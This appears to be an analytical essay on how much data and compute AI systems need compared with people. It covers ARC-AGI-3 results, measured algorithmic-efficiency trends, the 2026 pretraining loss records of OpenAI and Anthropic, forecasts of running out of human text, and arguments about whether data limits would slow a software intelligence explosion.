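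ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, compares people and models that have both had long preparation. It consists of 135 original games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the goal as well as the rules. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. For each level, the score is

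$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a typical successful person needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person it is compared with scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The formula counts only actions in the game, not how long the AI thinks between them. ARC Prize first used the second-best person as its standard, but switched to the median of those who completed the level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could otherwise decide the comparison.

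The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person could complete them all.

At the launch, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. In November, three companies had models above 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

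These results depend on how much the model can remember. In the standard test, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the comparison with them seems fairer when the model can keep its reasoning too.

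Models from outside the leading companies can now do well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The model tested its guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It did not train on the test games.

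Language models now also use prior knowledge much as people do, which the program in Dubey's experiment could not do. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 of their successful runs with runs by language models. People drew analogies with things outside the game in 26% of these runs, and models did so in 22% of theirs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model noticed that a game resembled peg solitaire. People more often described rules loosely, such as "the enemy follows me", while models tended to record exact coordinates and timings.

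On short, unfamiliar games, the best models no longer need more experience than people do. This contradicts the second premise for one kind of learning, but the games may be less unfamiliar to the models than they seem, because a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for practice. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

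Using so few actions also took a great deal of computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted.

### What the four positions disagree about

Patel's best remaining evidence comes from training after pretraining. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each skill. The LessWrong post replies that a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Both are right, because they describe different kinds of learning. A model learns quickly from text in its context window but doesn't retain what it learned afterward, and a lasting skill still takes training on many examples.

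The post argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison, and that known methods could mostly close the rest. It lists world models, replay of past experience, better reward functions and continual learning (learning that persists after a model goes into use). Most of these would take more computation. The argument's weak point is that nobody has yet combined these methods into a system that learns as broadly as a person does.

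In an EA Forum post, Yarrow Bouchard draws the opposite lesson. Bouchard argues that nobody knows how to close the gap, and takes this as evidence that human-level general AI isn't near. The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this argument as it applies to quick learning within a task, but they don't show how a system could keep what it learns.

Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He agrees that a teenager's 30 hours of practice and Waymo's training data are not comparable, because the teenager also has life experience. The post originally presented him as treating the teenager's quick progress as evidence that current algorithms are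 far from the brain's, but he replied that this was not his argument.

The post's author accepted the correction and agreed that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning world models that carry over to new situations. But the author doubts that the human way of learning would be easier, because the resulting network might be too big to run in a car. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If that means two years without a break, the system would drive for 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as a teenager practices, and cover about 1/380 of the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

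## How fast data and compute requirements fall

Comparisons between AI systems and people go out of date because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same results with less data or computation. They have measured how fast these requirements fall for video games, simulated robots, photographs and text. Most of these measurements are of computation, which can fall a lot while the amount of data needed stays the same.

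### Holding the result fixed

A new record score can come from a better method or just from more data or computation. To separate these causes, researchers pick a result that an older system achieved and measure how much data each later system needs to match it. Dorner defines sample efficiency this way, and the same method can be used for computation.

If a requirement falls by a factor *F* over *T* months, then

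$$\text{halving time} = \frac{T}{\log_2 F}$$

In late 2021, EfficientZero needed 1/500 of the Atari play that DQN had used about 80 months earlier. That is about nine halvings, or one roughly every nine months. Two famous programs are weak evidence of a trend, so it is better to use all the published results in between.

This method leaves out tasks that no earlier system could do on any budget. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) suggests that such new abilities probably account for more of AI's progress than the efficiency gains it measured.

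### Practice needed for games and simulated robots

Dorner made the main measurement of sample efficiency. He collected training curves from published papers on Atari games and simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. He used each curve to find how many frames a program needed to reach a set score. He then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each publication date.

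| Task | Sample efficiency doubles every | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median score over 57 games | 10 to 18 months | – |
| Control, with exact positions and speeds from the simulator | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
| Control, with only images | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

If sample efficiency doubles every 10 months, the number of frames needed falls by 56% a year. If it doubles every 18 months, the number falls by 37% a year. The Atari estimates vary with the target score. Dorner found a doubling time of 11 months for matching DQN's score and 18 months for matching that of C51, a stronger program from 2017. The C51 figure is uncertain because the best result changed only once in three years.

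Progress was also uneven. Sample efficiency on Atari improved little in 2016. In 2017 researchers began to train networks to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average, and several improvements quickly followed. Dorner found no further gain on the full set of 57 games after 2018.

The trend for control from images is the fastest, but it is also the least reliable because the benchmark dates only from 2018. If it continued, a program would learn one of the walking tasks from a single frame within six and a half years. Dorner considers this almost certainly impossible, so the exponential trend has to end fairly soon for tasks that already need few samples.

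Some of the measured progress may come from researchers paying more attention to sample efficiency over time, rather than from better underlying methods. Early papers had little reason to tune for few samples, because simulated frames were very easy to generate. When researchers retuned Rainbow, using up to 32 times as many network updates per sample, it became more than ten times as sample-efficient on Atari. Dorner doubts that growing attention had a large effect on the trend, since the earliest programs did not need many more samples than his fitted curves would suggest.

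He could not measure progress on physical robots because the robot benchmarks at the time had too few published results. He also left out programs that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Those programs can't benefit from better exploration, so he expects their sample efficiency to improve more slowly in the long run.

The largest projects used more practice even as efficiency improved. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game (39 days of play) to 90 billion (almost 48 years), a 450-fold increase that amounts to doubling about every seven months. Faster simulation made this possible. DQN took 9.5 days to train on its 200 million frames, while MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours, about 1,900 times as many per second.

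The best median score doubled about every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from more frames and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame.

### Computation needed for images and text

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in deep learning. AlexNet labeled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match that with 44 times less computation. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, faster than computer chips improved over the same period.

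They also divided the saving into fewer passes over the photographs and less computation per pass.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computation per pass | Total reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 11 times | None (2.6 times more) | 4.3 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

Hernandez and Brown use "data efficiency" to mean fewer passes through the same photographs. Their AlexNet trained on the full collection 90 times, and EfficientNet about four times. Someone with only a twentieth of the photographs therefore could not assume that EfficientNet would do as well.

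The result also depends on when training stops. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and counting only those would reduce the 44-fold saving to 30-fold. For the newer networks, just smoothing the schedule that sets the size of each parameter update often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used published results from 231 models, most of which they did not run themselves. They started from the Chinchilla scaling formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

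$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times 2^{\,t/T_N} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D \times 2^{\,t/T_D}$$

Here *t* is the time since a reference date, and *T*ₙ and *T*ᴅ are the doubling times for "effective" parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the doubling time for effective compute, *T*ᴄ, follows from the other two:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

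Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Compute would also halve every 8.4 months if the text needed halved every 12 months and the parameters needed halved every 28, or the other way round, so the estimate doesn't show how fast data requirements fell.

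A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, equivalent to halving the compute required every 4.6 months. Part of the difference may come from how performance is measured. The forum post *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (May 2025) gives a guess of somewhat less than threefold a year for algorithmic improvement judged by loss alone, but about 4.5-fold when judged by useful tasks. It suggests that developers had shifted their focus from loss to reinforcement learning and better data, which may improve performance on tasks much more than they improve loss.

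### Improvements that depend on scale

The rate found by Ho and colleagues compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

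They explain the rest by arguing that the most important inventions were scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with training compute. The biggest was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the factor was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets.

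The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text was another improvement that mattered more at larger scale. OpenAI's earlier rule worked about as well for small models but wasted more compute as budgets grew.

| Source of the gain, at 2023 budgets | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From OpenAI's earlier advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
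| Everything else in the reconstruction | About 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for about 10.3 of the 11.7 total doublings, or 88%. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000. It leaves out better training text because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for it too uncertain.

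A rate such as "halving every eight months" may partly measure how fast developers increased their budgets, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with budget even without new inventions. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Progress therefore looks fast compared with an LSTM and much slower compared with an early transformer, which a modern one beats by roughly the same factor at large and small budgets.

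Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could remove the effect of a bigger compute budget from its estimate of efficiency gains. Suppose it trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company will probably report a gain of about 3.3 times. It should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at a constant budget is 2.5 times.

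Davidson expects the correction to be small for companies that compare methods every few months, because their budgets don't grow much in that time. The correction matters far more for a comparison from 2017 to 2023, because fourfold annual growth would have increased budgets about 4,000-fold.

### Better text and better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of training text directly. They collected a public text collection and an openly published model recipe, which includes the network's design and training settings, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and a 2025 recipe with 2019 text, and repeated some runs with different random starts.

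They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They did not use loss because the models were trained on different texts, so any choice of test text would have favoured some models over others. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget they tried, the improvement in training text from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two effects were nearly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

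If the two savings multiply, the compute requirement fell about 44-fold over six years, halving every 13 months. The modest gain from models fits what Gundlach and colleagues found, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer.

The training text changed much more. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A recent collection such as UltraFineWeb starts with copies of a large part of the web and keeps only the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

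If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, a 12-fold saving in compute cuts both the number of training tokens and the size of the model by a factor of about 3.5, because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. The filter also has to discard a great deal of text to find the best pages, so the developer has to collect more text even though the model trains on less. This kind of efficiency doesn't help someone who has only a small collection, such as the written records of a rare language.

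The experiment also gives little evidence about the effects of data scarcity. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText would have supplied enough text without repetition. Reaching Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens with OpenWebText alone would have taken more than 1,600 passes. The growth of text collections must therefore have mattered for large models in a way that these small runs could not measure.

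Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for leading models. Their largest budget was about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. Useless text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb poor text along with the good. Strict filtering could even hurt a large model, because it leaves less text and the developer has to repeat what remains dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that a larger collection of lower average quality works better in that case. The problem is worse for companies that train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests.

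They also think that their experiment undervalues work on models. Much of that work makes it possible to use more compute, by keeping very large runs stable or fitting them into the memory of available chips. A technique that prevents a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also did not test synthetic text, which is written by models. They have no particular reason to think that synthetic text will add little, but if it does, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because developers can only filter the web so many times.

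For small models, there is good evidence that better text saved more compute after 2019 than better designs did. For the largest models, better designs could have saved more.

Large savings seem possible at bigger scales. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that the company had matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. The run used about half as much compute as GPT-3, or 16,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. But comparing two finished models doesn't separate the effects of training text, model design and size. Overtraining can explain part of such a gap, because it uses extra compute to keep a model small.

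### The loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading companies rarely publish how much text or compute they use, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a language model is in effect a program for compressing data, and that its progress at compression is the key to understanding AI progress. He hopes developers will use loss in shared safety standards.

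The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say they know this code isn't available elsewhere, so a model can't have memorized it from the web. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's chart is the usual pretraining loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values.

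| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look small, but a loss of 0.76 means that the model could compress the code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

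METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about a year at the later one.

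Anthropic responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. The two companies' values are not directly comparable because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

As compute grows steadily, loss normally falls more and more slowly. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that a better model could still avoid. The first tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.053, and the next by only 0.035. OpenAI's loss on code follows a different curve, but steady scaling alone still would not explain an acceleration.

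OpenAI may have found much better training methods. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, which is indirect support. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outside estimates were usually too high. However, this evidence is about Anthropic, and it concerns capabilities in general as well as loss.

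LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and quickly used the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but thinks METR should have presented it as the default.

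OpenAI's record fits this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had a loss similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss by training a bigger model, but its next models did not continue in that direction. Part of the steep fall in 2026 thus looks like delayed progress.

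Part of the acceleration could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts it, but mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in tokens. GPT-4o introduced a larger vocabulary, whose tokens tend to cover more characters and are therefore harder to predict. If tokens became 10% longer, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the slow period after GPT-4 would then look slower than it was. This change would not explain the fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 unless the tokens changed again.

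The choice of test text could matter too. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining. A company that increased this share would probably lower its models' loss on code without making them any better at learning from text in general.

Delayed scaling and two years of accumulated research probably best explain most of the acceleration. Much of that research presumably produced better algorithms, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed compared with scaling, because the chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would show whether the newer ones reach a lower loss with the same compute.

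Even that chart would not show how much data the models need. A company can lower a model's loss by training on ten times as much text, by choosing better text, by training a larger model on the same text repeatedly, or by learning more from each token. All four produce the same downward curve, but training on more text increases the need for data, while learning more from each token reduces it.

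Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from practice. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, well before the break in OpenAI's loss record. Neither company's curve includes the number of practice tasks behind that earlier acceleration.

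To measure how much text its training methods need, a company would have to train models with its old and new methods on the same limited collection and compare how much text each method needed to reach a given loss. Kim and colleagues did this, but with only 200 million tokens. The published loss records contain no such comparison for models trained on trillions of tokens.

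## What the need for data implies for the pace of progress

A shortage of data could slow AI progress even while companies keep buying more chips. The argument is that models have so far improved largely because developers gave them more and better data. In Patel and Han's small models, for example, better text saved over three times as much compute as better designs did. The supply of human data grows slowly, so if nothing can replace it, progress has to slow.

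### When human text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) is the best-known forecast of a data shortage. It estimates how much public human-written text exists, projects how much the largest training runs will use, and uses both figures to estimate the year in which the two amounts will meet.

To estimate the supply, they started with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that repeating it makes it worth 3 to 5 times as much. With a middle value for each range, the useful supply is

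$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 3.9 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

In 2024, the largest training datasets contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on the growth of compute, and estimated a median date of 2028 for reaching that size, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The web's growth rate makes little difference. If the web grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, it would contain about 2.4 times as much text after a decade, which is equal to one year's growth in demand for training data.

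Their original 2022 version projected that high-quality text would run out sooner, probably before 2026. Two findings moved the date later. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than hand-picked collections, so much more text counted as good enough. Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that text keeps most of its value when a model trains on it several times.

Open models have roughly followed the projected trend, which implies datasets of 24 to 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released that year, trained on 36 trillion and about 40 trillion tokens, though those totals may include repeated text. Training compute, however, is far below the roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which a model that follows the Chinchilla rule would need 400 trillion tokens. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 10²⁶ the rule calls for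 only 18 trillion tokens.

Companies may still use far more text than recommended, because they prefer small models that are cheap to run. With compute fixed, the text needed grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so training at 100 times the recommended ratio takes ten times the text, or 180 trillion tokens. If a shortage of text arrives around 2028, it will result partly from this choice, and a company could postpone it by training larger models that cost more to run.

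Finding more human text would help only briefly. Private messages and closed social networks contain a great deal, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay running out by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy. They also calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

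### What can replace human text

Better use of existing text has a similar limit. Demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, so halving the amount needed delays the date by less than ten months. Averaging several models, or making one model ten times larger than the optimum, cuts the text needed by a factor of 3.5 to 4, which delays the date by about a year and a half. Repeating text adds no further delay, because the 400 trillion already includes repetition. To postpone the date indefinitely, researchers would have to reduce the text needed by a factor of 2.4 every year, and nobody has measured whether they do.

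Models can write enough text. OpenAI's alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Mixing in human text reduces this problem, and in mathematics and programming a checker can throw out the mistakes.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. For example, a company might have plenty of finished financial models but no record of how an analyst builds one. More finished models wouldn't fill that gap in coverage. A practice environment might, but someone who knows the job well would have to design the tasks.

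That knowledge can be scarce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for leading laboratories. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing good attacks takes top specialists, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

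So far, replacements for human data have been good enough to prevent a general slowdown. Forethought holds that the limited supply of good web text reduced the gains from pretraining in 2025, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell faster in 2026. The claim that nothing can replace human data is therefore too strong for skills that a program can check, but more plausible for work where good results are hard to recognize or slow to appear.

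### Effective horizon

How long a result takes to appear can matter as much as the number of samples. The clearest statement of this is in a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually known as the "biological anchors" report. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a model with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, using the human brain as a guide to how much calculation such a model would need. For most of its scenarios, the formula is

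$$\text{training compute} = \text{samples} \times \text{effective horizon} \times \text{compute per second of activity}$$

The effective horizon is how much activity a learner must go through before it gets one useful signal about how well it did. It is measured in "subjective seconds". A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. A person reading takes in three or four words in that time.

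Suppose a model needs a trillion samples and uses 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of activity. These are round numbers chosen for the example.

| | A signal every second | A signal every day |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 1 second | 86,400 seconds |
| Total activity | 32,000 years | 2.7 billion years |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

Today's companies could reach the first amount. The second is 86,400 times as large. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and estimated a median date of about 2050.

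That date now looks much too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra put the improvement at about 30% a year, relying mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurements of image recognition and rounding them down. The actual improvement was about threefold a year. Together with faster growth in computing, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives 2030.

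The correction also makes the horizon less important. Growing 86,400-fold takes almost nine years at the original forecast's rate but less than five at the corrected rate.

Other critics objected to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, did not trust the comparisons with biology and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on one or two guesses, chiefly that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also pointed out that little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, but that Nostalgebraist was right that much depended on a few weak estimates.

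The formula also seems to overstate how much training long tasks need, because it multiplies every sample by the full horizon. Today's models first learn most of what they know from signals that arrive with every token, then practise on longer tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, made only 5.3 million complete attempts after pretraining on trillions of tokens. Long tasks can also provide feedback before they are finished. A programmer may take a day to finish a feature but see test results every few minutes.

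### Experience that nobody can hurry

Faster chips speed up simulations but not real-world trials. A million real-world trials lasting one day each take about 2,740 years in sequence, or 2.7 years on 1,000 machines if the trials are independent of each other. If researchers have to study the results of each round of trials before designing the next, ten four-month rounds take more than three years, regardless of the number of machines.

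Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects such delays to matter even in work on AI itself. He told Transformer that the data for many of the skills involved doesn't exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks enough delays of this sort would add several years.

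Companies trained self-driving cars partly by self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, but the work has taken decades instead of hours because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on the road. Delays are even longer in medicine, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which drugs slow ageing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that such experiments will hold back even very capable systems.

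Robots have no equivalent of the web. People wrote billions of pages for their own reasons before anyone trained a model on them, but hardly anyone records the forces and joint angles involved in folding a towel. At 2,000 words an hour, a person would need about 640,000 years to hear or read Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. A fleet of 10,000 robots running nonstop would need 64 years to collect as many hours of experience. A model may learn more or less from an hour of handling objects than from an hour of text, so these figures show only the scale of the problem.

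Robots may not need nearly that much experience of their own. Dreamer 4 needed a record of the players' actions for only a small part of its Minecraft video. If the same is true of physical work, ordinary video could supply most of the data, and robots would only have to supply the part that connects movements to results. But Minecraft has simple, consistent physics, and a video doesn't show how hard someone is gripping a glass.

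Simulators can multiply a small amount of real data many times over. The driving program that Cornelisse and colleagues trained had about a million hours of simulated practice for every hour of human demonstration. This works for driving because programmers can describe a car's motion fairly well. A simulator of cloth, food or a crowded kitchen may be inaccurate, and a robot trained in it would learn the simulator's errors.

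A world model could learn those details from recordings, but sceptics see a circular problem. As Transformer explains their view, models don't understand messy settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have trained on such data. Real trials can probably ease this problem, since each round can correct the model and make the next round of simulated practice more useful, but these trials can't be sped up the way simulation can.

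### Whether AI could solve the problem itself

Forethought argues that these estimates of future data needs are too high because they assume today's algorithms. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, they could look for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. Much of this work could happen inside a data centre, because many experiments can use the same data. Progress in AI software would then speed up further AI research, a process Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

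With such an algorithm, an AI might learn a job quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of working experience, or about 670,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That is a tenth of the time Waymo's cars have spent driving themselves. It would be plenty for a system that learns like a person, though today's models might need far more.

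Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks may also work on physical ones. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. The transformer was first designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people also use it to study string theory. Researchers could also test each new algorithm on unfamiliar tasks, which evolution could not do.

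These examples show that the same algorithm can learn many things, but not that it will learn all of them from little data. MuZero works well with plenty of practice but did badly on Atari with only two hours, and Chen and colleagues' method for reusing game experience helped little in mazes. An algorithm that needs few samples for programming, where tests give quick feedback, might need many more for management or surgery.

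Forethought accepts that the need for data would slow progress in two ways. Human experts can supply examples only up to their own level, so an AI that surpasses them has to construct better examples itself, which takes computation. Models also learned existing methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that don't exist for new methods, so an AI might understand its own inventions less well than it understands the transformer.

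According to Forethought, neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. This holds only if the percentage delay stays roughly the same. If the improvements instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months, and progress would not accelerate. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time. He guesses that AI would then automate most work in competitive industries within a year, although companies might refuse to share their data.

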